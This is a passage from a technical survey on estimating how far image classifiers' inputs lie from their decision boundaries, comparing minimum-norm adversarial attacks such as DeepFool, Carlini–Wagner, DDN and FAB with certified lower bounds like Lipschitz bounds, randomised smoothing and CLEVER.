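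There is more reason to suspect masking in the robust MNIST network in *SuperDeepFool*, where the Carlini–Wagner attack changed the label of fewer than 5% of the images while other methods succeeded on all of them. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did not test for masking. They say that their own method is also vulnerable to it, and that there is no standard way to adapt methods of this kind to deal with it.

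### Can the errors change a ranking?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed DeepFool partly to compare the robustness of different classifiers. If it overestimated every margin by the same factor, comparisons between networks would still be correct. But the factor varies widely. *SuperDeepFool* gives median distances for three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, here called A, B and C:

| Network | DeepFool | DeepFool, then line search | SuperDeepFool, then line search | Smallest of six methods |
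|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| B | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| C | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

DeepFool ranks B well above C, even with a line search, but SuperDeepFool and four other methods all rank C above B. DeepFool's median for B is almost twice the smallest one found, while its median for C is only about 30% larger than the smallest, so B's apparent advantage comes from DeepFool's search. The smaller figures do not prove that C has the larger margins, because they too are upper bounds, and a proof would need a lower bound for C above 0.91. But they do show that DeepFool's figures are not good evidence that B has the larger margins.

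DeepFool can also understate or overstate the difference between two networks, even when it ranks them correctly. On ImageNet, its median distance for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 4.4 times that for the ordinary one, while SuperDeepFool's was almost 9 times as large. In another experiment, adding max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch, to ResNet-18 raised DeepFool's median from 0.40 to 0.90, an increase of 125%. SuperDeepFool's median rose from 0.16 to 0.21, or about 30%.

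If DeepFool overestimates distances by a factor between $a$ and $b$, where $b$ is larger, one network's DeepFool distance must be more than $b/a$ times another's to show that its true distance is also larger. Across the networks in *SuperDeepFool*, DeepFool's median distance is about 1.3 to 4.4 times the smallest median found, so the distances would have to differ by a factor of about 3.4 or more. The distances for the two ImageNet networks differ by enough, but those in many published comparisons would not.

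In the original DeepFool measurements, for example, CaffeNet's normalised margin was only 1.4 times GoogLeNet's, and the CIFAR-10 LeNet's was only 1.3 times NIN's. Both differences are too small to rank the networks safely from DeepFool's figures alone. The search method of Szegedy and colleagues produced the same order for LeNet and NIN, but no second method confirmed the order for CaffeNet and GoogLeNet.

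## Which other search methods estimate the distance?

A minimum-norm attack has to change the label while keeping the perturbation small. At each iteration, DeepFool takes what appears to be the shortest step to the decision boundary, but it never shortens the total perturbation afterwards. Other methods pursue both goals throughout the search, but they usually need many more gradient computations.

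### A weighted sum of length and score

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) combines the two goals in a single objective. Let $g(x + r)$ be the original class's lead over its strongest competitor, in logits, with $g = 0$ once the label has changed. The attack uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\|r\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x + r).$$

The toy classifier shows the effect of the weight $c$. At $(5, 3)$ the lead is 2, and it shrinks by $\sqrt{2}$ per unit of distance on the shortest path to the boundary. After a distance $t$ the objective is $t^2 + c(2 - \sqrt{2}\,t)$, which is smallest at $t = c/\sqrt{2}$. With $c = 1$ the search stops halfway, at $(4.5, 3.5)$, and the label stays the same. With $c = 2$ it reaches the boundary at $(4, 4)$. A larger $c$ leaves the minimum there, because beyond the boundary the objective depends only on the length. In general,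 reaching a flat boundary at distance $\Delta$ requires $c \geq 2\Delta/a$, where $a$ is the rate at which the lead shrinks.

The right weight thus depends on the margin itself, which is unknown. Carlini and Wagner find it by binary search, running a full gradient descent for each value they try. They look for the smallest $c$ that changes the label, because with a large $c$ the first steps move quickly towards a label change and do little to keep the perturbation short. On MNIST, the perturbation's length at this smallest $c$ was within 5% of its length at the best $c$ in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

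In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best $c$ for MNIST digits ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed larger values. The formula predicts this if their margins are larger or their logits change more slowly.

Carlini and Wagner also tested seven versions of the score term, and the best produced perturbations about a third as long as the worst. Logits worked well because they change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial perturbation. With probabilities, which do not, a $c$ large enough to start the search is far too large near the boundary. The attack keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1 by writing it as $(\tanh w + 1)/2$ and searching over $w$. It can also restart from random points near the image,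 in case the first descent gets stuck.

On Inception v3, an ImageNet network, Carlini and Wagner report an average distance of 0.32 for their attack and 0.91 for DeepFool. Rony and colleagues compared the two attacks on the same architecture and got the opposite order, with 0.47 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.38 for DeepFool, although DeepFool failed on 1.5% of their images. Carlini and Wagner wrote their own version of DeepFool, while Rony and colleagues used the Foolbox library's version and ported the Carlini–Wagner attack to another framework.

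### Adjusting the weight during the search

The augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique in constrained optimisation, updates the weight as the search proceeds. In its simplest form it minimises

$$\|r\|_2^2 + \mu\, g(x + r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, g(x + r)^2,$$

then adds the remaining lead $g$ to the weight $\mu$ and minimises again. For the toy classifier, starting with $\mu = 0$, the first minimum is at $(4.5, 3.5)$, where the lead is 1. The weight becomes 1, and the next minimum is at $(4.25, 3.75)$, where the lead is 0.5. The lead halves in every round, and $\mu$ approaches 2, the value that the binary search would have found for $c$.

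*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) found this plain version too slow to compete with existing attacks. Its method, ALMA, updates the perturbation and the weight together at every step, rather than completing each minimisation before updating the weight. It smooths the weight with a moving average to limit sudden changes. ALMA also works with distances other than norms, such as SSIM and LPIPS, two measures of how similar images look to people.

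### Separate control of direction and length

Rony and colleagues avoid the weight altogether. Their method, DDN (for "decoupled direction and norm"), keeps a current length $\epsilon$ and repeats three operations:

1. Take a step along the gradient of the loss. The step has a preset size, whatever the gradient's length.
2. Increase $\epsilon$ by 5% if the current point still has its original label, and otherwise reduce it by 5%.
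3. Rescale the whole perturbation to length $\epsilon$ and clip the pixel values to their allowed range.

DDN returns the shortest perturbation found during the search that changes the label. Where the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, the gradient no longer changes its direction, and the steps alternately lengthen and shorten it across the boundary. Each pair of steps multiplies the length by $1.05 \times 0.95 = 0.9975$, so the search approaches the boundary in increments of 0.25%.

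The next table shows the average distances that Rony and colleagues measured over successful attacks, with the number of gradient computations in brackets.

| Data set | Carlini–Wagner | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 (54,007) | 1.456 | 1.424 | 1.969 (98) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 (36,009) | 0.150 | 0.148 | 0.180 (25) |
| ImageNet | 0.469 (21,309) | 0.383 | 0.362 | 0.380 (41) |

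With 100 steps, DDN found average distances within 5% of Carlini–Wagner's on MNIST and shorter ones on the other two data sets, with far less computation. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN took under ten minutes, while Carlini–Wagner took more than 35 hours. DeepFool failed on a quarter of the MNIST digits, so its average there leaves out the hardest cases.

The ranking was different on ImageNet, where DeepFool had the lowest median at 0.27, followed by DDN at 0.32 and Carlini–Wagner at 0.40. Rounding may explain part of DDN's disadvantage. Rony and colleagues rounded every pixel value to one of 256 levels during the search, but a perturbation of length 0.32, spread evenly over the 268,203 values in an ImageNet image, changes each by about a sixth of a level. DDN was therefore estimating the distance to the nearest misclassified 8-bit image, which is at least as large as the input margin.

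*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor and colleagues, 2021) introduced FMN, which extends the idea behind DDN to the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms and to the number of changed values. *HO-FMN* (2024), which presents a method for tuning FMN's settings, describes FMN as alternating between two steps. One step lowers an upper limit on the perturbation's length as long as the label has changed, and the other moves the perturbation towards a label change within that limit. The limit starts at infinity, so it does not restrict the first steps. Pintor and colleagues report that FMN only matched the best earlier attacks in the Euclidean norm but clearly improved on earlier attacks in the other norms.

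In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) describe a related method that first reaches the boundary quickly and then moves along it to reduce the distance. They stress the trade-off between speed and accuracy, since iterative methods can keep finding shorter perturbations when they run longer.

### DeepFool's step with a pull towards the input

The closest relative of DeepFool is FAB, the "fast adaptive boundary" attack, from Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Like DeepFool, it linearises the network at the current point $x_i$ and picks the nearest linearised boundary. Let $P_i(z)$ be the point on that boundary closest to $z$, among points within the pixel limits. FAB projects both the current point and the original input $x$, and mixes the results:

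$$x_{i+1} = (1 - \alpha)\, P_i(x_i) + \alpha\, P_i(x).$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is DeepFool's step, apart from the pixel limits. The second term pulls the search towards the part of the boundary that lies straight ahead of the original input. When the label changes, FAB moves part of the way back towards the input and continues from there, keeping the shortest perturbation found.

In the ellipse example, the pull removes most of DeepFool's overestimate of the distance. From $(3, 1)$, DeepFool ended near $(1.993, 0.085)$, at a distance of 1.361. Projecting the input onto the tangent at that point gives $(1.870, 0.807)$. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1 and FAB's other refinements left out, the search moves a tenth of the way there, to $(1.981, 0.157)$. After four such steps it is near $(1.935, 0.254)$, which is 1.300 from the input, compared with 1.297 for the nearest boundary point. SuperDeepFool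 uses the same projection but moves the whole way at once, which is why it jumped back and forth on this ellipse.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that FAB needs no weight to balance the perturbation's length against the classifier's score. But while DDN uses only the gradient's direction, FAB also relies on its length, because that length determines where the linearised boundary lies.

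### Searching with labels alone

A search can estimate the distance from predicted labels even when a network returns only a label or has misleading gradients. It starts from any input that the network labels differently from $x$, then bisects the line between that input and $x$ to find a boundary point.

The next task is to estimate the boundary's normal there. The program adds many small random vectors to the boundary point and checks the label each time. It then averages the vectors, with a plus sign if they led to the new label and a minus sign if they led to the old one. The parts parallel to the boundary tend to cancel, while the parts along the normal accumulate. For a flat boundary in $d$ dimensions and $B$ random unit vectors, the angle $\theta$ between the estimate and the true normal satisfies approximately

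$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi d / (2B)}}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, the angle is still about 82 degrees after 100 checks, and reducing it to 45 degrees takes about 4,800. For a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photograph, reaching 45 degrees takes about 236,000 checks. Accurate label-only searches therefore need many checks.

HopSkipJump (Chen and colleagues, 2020) steps from the boundary point along the estimated normal into the other class, then bisects back towards the input, so each round ends closer to the input. GeoDA (Rahmati and colleagues, 2020) instead starts from the original input and follows the estimated normal until it meets the boundary. If the boundary is flat and the normal is exact, this finds the nearest boundary point in one round. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, place GeoDA among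 methods that use the local shape of the boundary.

### AttackBench's comparison

Most papers that introduce an attack report that it beats its predecessors, but their test conditions differ. *AttackBench* ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks under the same conditions, on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. It allowed each attack up to 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image, enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The benchmark recorded the shortest successful perturbation found at any point in the run, even if the attack returned a longer one.

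For each image, the shortest perturbation from any attack serves as the best known distance. The benchmark then plots robust accuracy against perturbation size for each attack and compares the areas under the curves. The area has a simple meaning that connects it to the average margin. Robust accuracy at size $\epsilon$ is the share of images with a distance above $\epsilon$, so the area under the curve is the average distance, with misclassified images counted as zero. If $\rho$ is the accuracy on unperturbed images, $\epsilon_0$ the largest best known distance, $m_*$ the average best known distance and $m$ the attack's own average, capped at $\epsilon_0$, then the attack's optimality score is

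$$\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - m}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - m_*}.$$

A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best known distance on every image, but lower scores are not percentages of the distance. Suppose $\rho = 1$, $\epsilon_0 = 0.5$ and $m_* = 0.1$. An attack that finds an average distance of 0.2, twice the best known, still scores 75%. An attack that scores 98% finds an average of 0.108, which is 8% too large.

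In the Euclidean norm, DDN ranked first on both data sets, with an average score of 92.9% on CIFAR-10. APGD, an attack that looks for the highest loss within a fixed perturbation size, had the same average after rounding. *AttackBench* turned it into a distance estimator by doubling or halving the size until it bracketed the smallest successful one, and then bisecting. FMN followed at 90.8%, while the Foolbox version of DeepFool reached 40.6%. Scores for the individual CIFAR-10 networks show much larger differences:

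| Attack and library | Ordinary training | Certified defence | Adversarial training, confidence-calibrated | k-winners-take-all | Adversarial training, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 |
| FMN, AdvLib | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 |
| FAB, AdvLib | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 |
| ALMA, AdvLib | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, AdvLib | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 |
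| DeepFool, Foolbox | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 |

ALMA was the best of these six on two networks and far behind DDN on two others. FAB did well everywhere except on the k-winners-take-all network, where it did almost as badly as DeepFool. That network keeps only the largest outputs in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so its logits jump as the input changes. FAB and DeepFool probably do badly on it because they use the gradient's length to predict where the boundary is. Nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise or project the gradient, so their step size doesn't depend on the gradient's length. The benchmark included no gradient-free attacks, so even the best known distances for this network may be much too long.

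The common limit of 2,000 passes put Carlini–Wagner at a disadvantage, because its whole search for $c$ had to fit within that limit. DeepFool used far fewer passes than the limit allowed. On the ordinary network it stopped after about 160, and a larger limit would not have improved its result.

Scores for two implementations of the same attack could differ as much as scores for two different attacks. On the ordinary network, the original FMN code scored 97.6% and Foolbox's version scored 66.2%. On ImageNet, APGD scored 95.9% in the AdvLib library but 36.2% in its original code, which used a different loss by default. On the calibrated network, DDN scored 98.0% in a version labelled "NQ", presumably for "no quantisation", and 82.4% in the standard version from the same library.

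The Carlini–Wagner attack scored 95.5% in CleverHans but 68.8% in ART on the network trained with extra data. ART, the library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), uses gradient descent with a line search, whereas Carlini and Wagner almost always used Adam, a faster optimiser. *AttackBench* also reports that some implementations of this attack and of FAB ran two backward passes when one was enough.

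Some scores are hard to reconcile with their definition, under which an attack that never changes a label should score zero. On the ordinary network, one version of APGD scored 66.2% even though it succeeded on only 5.2% of the images, about the share that such a network misclassifies without an attack. The lower scores therefore call for some caution.

There is less evidence for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to each other. One of the four ImageNet networks in *AttackBench* comes from work on robust vision transformers, but the benchmark gives only curves for it, without separate scores. Swaminathan and Akgün applied DeepFool-style steps followed by bisection to the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. They were looking for points inside a given decision region rather than measuring margins, and they say that the result is not an exact projection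 onto the region.

### A procedure for measuring margins

No single attack found the shortest perturbations on every network, so it is better to run several and keep the smallest distance found for each image. Rony and colleagues did this with Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and DDN on six networks, and the average distances were 1 to 8% lower than those from the best single attack.

Using the smallest of the three distances for each image can also correct a ranking of networks. On MNIST, DeepFool's average distance was 4.96 for an adversarially trained network from Madry and colleagues and 3.94 for one trained with DDN. The smallest distances averaged 1.69 and 2.45 respectively, reversing the order.

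These results support the following procedure:

1. Choose the norm, the pixel limits and the treatment of misclassified inputs, and apply them to every network. Leave out rounding unless the aim is to measure distances between 8-bit images.
2. Run at least two attacks that work differently, such as DDN and FAB, on the logits. Adding APGD with a search over sizes guards against cases like the k-winners-take-all network.
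3. Check every label again and discard perturbations that did not change it.
4. Shorten each remaining perturbation with a line search, above all if DeepFool found it.
5. Keep the shortest perturbation for each input.
6. Repeat the searches with several times as many steps and with new random starts, until the average stops falling.

The last check can show that a search is unfinished, but not that its result is correct. DDN's median on ImageNet fell by only about 1% between 100 and 1,000 steps, from 0.323 to 0.319, even though DeepFool had found a median of 0.266. A second attack is therefore more informative than a longer run of the first. If the attacks' results differ widely, or a label-only search on a few dozen inputs finds shorter perturbations than any of the attacks, the gradients may be misleading.

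Leaving out inputs for which every attack failed lowers the average distance, so these inputs need separate treatment. Rony and colleagues gave them a very large distance and reported the median, which a few such inputs barely change. A study that needs the mean should also state the number of failures.

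## Can the distance be bounded from below, or read from the network's scores?

Even the shortest perturbation found by several searches gives only an upper bound on the input margin. A guarantee needs a lower bound because it has to cover every perturbation up to some size, including those no attack has tried. A proven lower bound is called a certified radius. Lower bounds can also show that one network has a larger margin than another, when its lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound.

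### Exact computation for ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear within each of its many regions, so a solver can in principle find its exact margin. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose the input $z$ of a ReLU always lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$ in the region being searched. With a switch $a$ that is either 0 or 1, four linear constraints describe the output $y$ exactly:

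$$y \geq 0, \qquad y \geq z, \qquad y \leq u\,a, \qquad y \leq z - l\,(1 - a).$$

If $a = 1$, the second and fourth constraints force $y = z$. If $a = 0$, the first and third force $y = 0$. The layers between the ReLUs are already linear, so the solver can look for the smallest perturbation at which another class ties with the predicted one.

A complete setting of the switches picks out one linear region, where the smallest perturbation is easy to find. But 100 ReLUs allow up to $2^{100}$ settings, or about $10^{30}$. To avoid trying them all, the solver lets some switches take fractional values. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its solution is never longer than the best perturbation for any setting it covers. If the relaxed solution is longer than a label-changing perturbation already found, the solver can discard all those settings at once. The relaxed solutions also provide a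 valid lower bound if the run stops early.

The problem is NP-hard, but in practice the solving time depends mostly on how many ReLUs need a switch. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the region does not need one.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that verifying a network of a few hundred neurons could take hours for a single input. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues put the practical limit of exact methods at 100,000 activations in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024). That figure comes from the 2019 version of the paper by Tjeng and colleagues, so better solvers may have raised the limit since. ResNet-18 is a fairly small image classifier by current standards, but its usual CIFAR-10 form has about 557,000 ReLUs. Faster methods give up exactness and may not determine whether an input is robust. Ngnawé and colleagues report that even these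 methods are hard to scale to wide residual networks and large transformers.

### Dividing the logit margin by a Lipschitz constant

A bound on how fast the logits can change gives a lower bound on the distance with less computation. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $s$ never moves the output by more than $Ls$. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes the constant as the worst-case sensitivity of a network's outputs to small changes in its input.

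Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turn such a constant into a certified radius. Let $M$ be the logit margin at a correctly classified input $x$. A perturbation $r$ moves the vector of logits by at most $L\|r\|_2$. The fastest way to close the gap between two logits is to lower the higher one and raise the lower one equally. If each changes by $s$, the gap shrinks by $2s$ while the vector moves by only $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The gap therefore shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the movement of the vector, and no class can overtake the predicted one as long as $\sqrt{2}\,L\|r\|_2 < M$. This gives

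$$\Delta(x) \geq \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With a logit margin of $M = 2$ and a constant of $L = 10$, the certified radius is $2/14.14$, or 0.141. In the toy classifier, the logits are the input coordinates, so $L = 1$ and the bound at $(5, 3)$ is 1.41, which is the exact distance. Scaling the logits multiplies $M$ and $L$ by the same factor, so the bound does not change.

Computing the smallest valid Lipschitz constant $L$ of a deep network is NP-hard, so Tsuzuku and colleagues bound the constant of each layer separately and combine the bounds. The constants multiply when one layer follows another and add when the network sums the outputs of two branches. A ReLU has constant 1, and the constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

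Tsuzuku and colleagues find this maximum stretch by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the layer and its transpose to a random vector until the vector lines up with the most stretched direction. If the iteration stops early, the result is too small and would make the certified radius too large, so they add an error term. With one random start, they can show only that the corrected value is large enough with a probability of at least 20%, but this probability quickly approaches 1 with many starts. A singular value decomposition gives the stretch directly but is slower.

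Multiplying the constants assumes that each layer stretches most in the same direction the previous layer did. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 10, so the product is 100. But together they multiply both coordinates by 10, so the true constant is 10. With a logit margin of 2, the product would give a certified radius of 0.014 instead of 0.141. The error compounds with depth. If the product overstates the stretch by 50% at each of ten layers, the radius is about 58 times too small.

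Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the looseness on a small convolutional network with ordinary training. They used a variant of the bound that treats the last layer separately, and split the gap between the certified radius and DeepFool's distance into three factors:

| Source of the gap | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Multiplying layer constants instead of using the network's true constant | 39.9 |
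| Using the steepest slope anywhere instead of the steepest slope near the input | 1.13 |
| Dividing by the steepest nearby slope instead of following the actual path to the boundary | 1.82 |

Together, the factors make DeepFool's distance about 82 times the certified radius. DeepFool tends to overestimate the distance, so the true gap is probably smaller. Almost all of the gap comes from multiplying the constants. Knowing the slope near each input would have helped little in this network, unless it also replaced the product. The bound is useful mainly for networks trained to keep the product small relative to the logit margin.

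For networks with smooth activation functions, Weng and colleagues derive a bound that starts from the actual slope at the input. Let $\gamma$ be the predicted class's lead over a competitor, $b$ the length of the lead's gradient at the input, and $a$ the fastest rate at which this gradient can change within a ball around the input. After a distance $s$ in any direction, the lead is still at least $\gamma - bs - as^2/2$. The competitor therefore cannot overtake within the ball before

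$$s = \frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2a\gamma}}{a}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, $b = 1$ and $a = 0.4$, this bound is 0.85, while the one-step estimate is 1. A bound that uses only the steepest slope in the ball gives at most 0.77 for any choice of ball. But finding $a$ for a deep network is no easier than finding $L$. Weng and colleagues estimated $a$ by sampling in their experiments, so the resulting numbers are not certified.

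*Neural Expansion* (2026) proposes a radius that also uses the gradients at the input, but subtracts $\delta$ from the logit margin to allow for a linearisation error of up to that size. The radius is valid only if the error stays within $\delta$ all the way to the boundary, which the theorem assumes. For one MNIST network, the paper measured how far the linear approximation kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the true output of the second-to-last layer. A high cosine similarity shows that the two vectors point in similar directions, but it does not limit the size of the difference between them.

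### Randomised smoothing

Another way to obtain a certified radius is to change the classifier. Randomised smoothing takes any classifier $F$ and builds a new one, $G$, from it. To label an input, $G$ adds many samples of Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and returns the class that $F$ predicts most often. If $F$ predicts this class with probability $p > 1/2$ under the noise, the label of $G$ cannot change within

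$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function $\Phi$. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.28$, or 0.32.

The formula is the earlier one for noise at a flat boundary, solved for the distance. Moving the input by $r$ shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and some of them may leave the region where $F$ predicts the class. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, implies that among all regions containing a share $p$ of the original cloud, the one that loses most has a flat boundary perpendicular to $r$. Its share after the shift is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|r\|_2/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|r\|_2 < R$. A region of any other shape keeps at least this share, so the class remains the most frequent.

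The proof does not depend on the network's weights, gradients or depth, so it applies to networks of any size. However, the radius $R$ holds only for $G$, so it is not a lower bound on the margin of the original network $F$. A thin region of errors right next to the input contains very few of the noisy copies. $F$ can therefore have a margin close to zero at an input where $G$ has a certified radius of 0.32, and $F$ may even mislabel the input itself.

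In practice $p$ is unknown, and sampling gives only a lower bound on it at some level of confidence. Even if all $n$ noisy copies receive the same label, the bound at 99.9% confidence is only $0.001^{1/n}$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius can therefore be at most 0.62 for 1,000 copies and 0.95 for 100,000, so an average of these radii depends partly on the number of samples. A larger $\sigma$ raises the maximum radius, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which lowers $p$.

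### CLEVER's sampled gradients

CLEVER, short for "Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness", keeps the original network and tries to estimate its steepest slope near the input. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced it with this procedure for a given competing class:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around the input and compute the gradient of the predicted class's lead at each.
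2. Record the length of the longest gradient.
3. Repeat this 500 times and fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 recorded maxima.
4. Divide the lead at the input by the upper end of the fitted distribution. If the result exceeds 5, report 5.

The third step relies on extreme value theory, which says that the maxima of large samples, suitably rescaled, can follow only three types of distribution. Of these, only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end. If the fit is good, this upper end estimates the steepest slope in the ball, which may be steeper than any in the sample. At the reported speeds, the full procedure takes about 24 minutes per image and competing class for the ImageNet network MobileNet, and 74 minutes for Inception-v3. Using 50 or 100 repetitions instead of 500 was usually accurate enough.

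A genuine lower bound can never exceed the length of a perturbation that reaches the competing class. The paper's own results show that CLEVER's score sometimes does. The table gives average Euclidean distances to the class with the second-highest score:

| Network | Carlini–Wagner attack | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 1.504 | 0.987 |
| Convolutional with bounded ReLUs, MNIST | 1.404 | 1.583 |
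| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 0.287 | 0.234 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.212 | 0.134 |

For three of these seven networks, the average score is larger than the average distance the attack found, and for one it is more than twice as large. On Inception-v3 the average score is smaller, but the score exceeded the attack's distance for 15% of the images, and for 25% when the target was the least likely class. The paper describes the excess in the Inception-v3 cases as fairly small.

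The sampling may explain part of this. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, and the chance that a uniformly drawn point falls within 4.9 of the centre of a ball of radius 5 is about $10^{-27}$. The gradients therefore come from points almost 5 away from a CIFAR-10 image, while the boundary is often only 0.2 away. If the network is steeper near the image than far from it, the samples miss the steeper slopes between the image and the boundary, which matter most for estimating the distance.

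In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His staircase function is flat between jumps, so the sampled gradients miss its rise. CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, so he replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which satisfies the theory's condition. The narrower the ramps, the less likely a sample is to land on one. He also pointed out that computer rounding can turn a small gradient into zero. In either case, CLEVER returns a high score without warning the user.

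Weng and colleagues, who include the inventors of CLEVER, replied that the method is a tool for designers who know how their network works. It uses logits, so the softmax function cannot flatten the gradients. If the network begins with a staircase function, the designer can compute gradients as if it were absent. They tested this on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network, by reducing the images to 3 bits per colour or compressing them as JPEGs. For the runner-up class, the average score fell from 0.142 to 0.102 with reduced colour and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the hidden gradients no longer inflated it.

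The reply covers masking that the user knows about. Goodfellow had already granted that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in this case, and his objection about silent failures remains. Ignoring the staircase can also make the score too high. When a program reduces an image to 3 bits by dropping the lower bits, raising a pixel from level 31 to 32 changes the network's input by 32 levels. The substitute gradient leaves out the large effect that such a small perturbation can have.

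CLEVER's geometry has uses that do not require a bound. In *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) adapted it to rank street images by how much computation an attack on a pedestrian detector would need. They state that their score is not a certified radius.

### Ranking inputs by their logit margins

For some purposes, it is enough to know which inputs are closest to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if its logit margin ranks all inputs in the same order as their input margins. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every perturbation size $\epsilon$, some threshold on the logit margin separates the inputs with an input margin of at most $\epsilon$ from the rest. One run of a margin-consistent network would therefore be enough to flag a vulnerable input.

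A small Lipschitz constant does not ensure that logit margins rank inputs by their distance from the boundary. Suppose a network's logit margin can shrink by at most 10 per unit of distance, and two inputs are 0.1 and 0.2 from the boundary. Their margins can then be at most 1 and 2, respectively. Margins of 0.9 and 0.3 satisfy these limits but rank the inputs in the wrong order.

The team tested 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Most came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. They measured $\ell_\infty$ distances with the FAB attack on all 10,000 test images. As a check, they calculated the share of images that were classified correctly and had a measured distance above 8/255, then compared it to the robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The two figures differed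 by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100. The measured distances are still upper bounds, but this agreement makes large errors near 8/255 unlikely.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a value of 0.75 means the measures agree on 87.5% of pairs. The last column of the next table shows how many robust images a threshold would wrongly flag if it caught 95% of the images with a distance of up to 8/255.

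| Networks | Kendall's $\tau$ | Robust images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 17 CIFAR-10 networks | 0.68 to 0.82 | 13% to 33% |
| 13 CIFAR-100 networks | 0.74 to 0.85 | 12% to 30% |
| DI0, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 83% |
| XU80, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 83% |

The correlation did not depend on how robust the network was. It also held for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against Euclidean perturbations (0.66 to 0.80) and for five ImageNet networks (0.63 to 0.78), where the team used 1,000 images.

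The two exceptions, DI0 and XU80, come from training methods that directly enlarge the input margin. Such training might move the boundary without a matching change in the logit margins, but two networks are too few to establish this. A Euclidean network labelled DI02, apparently from the same source as DI0, reached 0.66, the lowest in its group but far above 0.28.

For these two networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network that takes the features in the second-to-last layer and predicts the distance. They used 5,000 training images whose distances they had measured, and kept 1,000 of them for validation. Using the predicted distances raised $\tau$ from 0.28 to 0.57 for DI0 and from 0.43 to 0.62 for XU80, and lowered the share of robust images wrongly flagged to 51% and 33%. The features therefore contain information about the distance that the logit margin does not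 capture. Even so, the predicted distances ranked the images less accurately for these two networks than the logit margins did for any of the other 30.

The team suggests that the correlation arises because the layers before the last one stretch distances by roughly the same factor around every input, at least in the direction of the boundary. Distances among the features would then be proportional to distances among the inputs. In support, they found that the distance between an image's features and those of its nearest adversarial example correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin.

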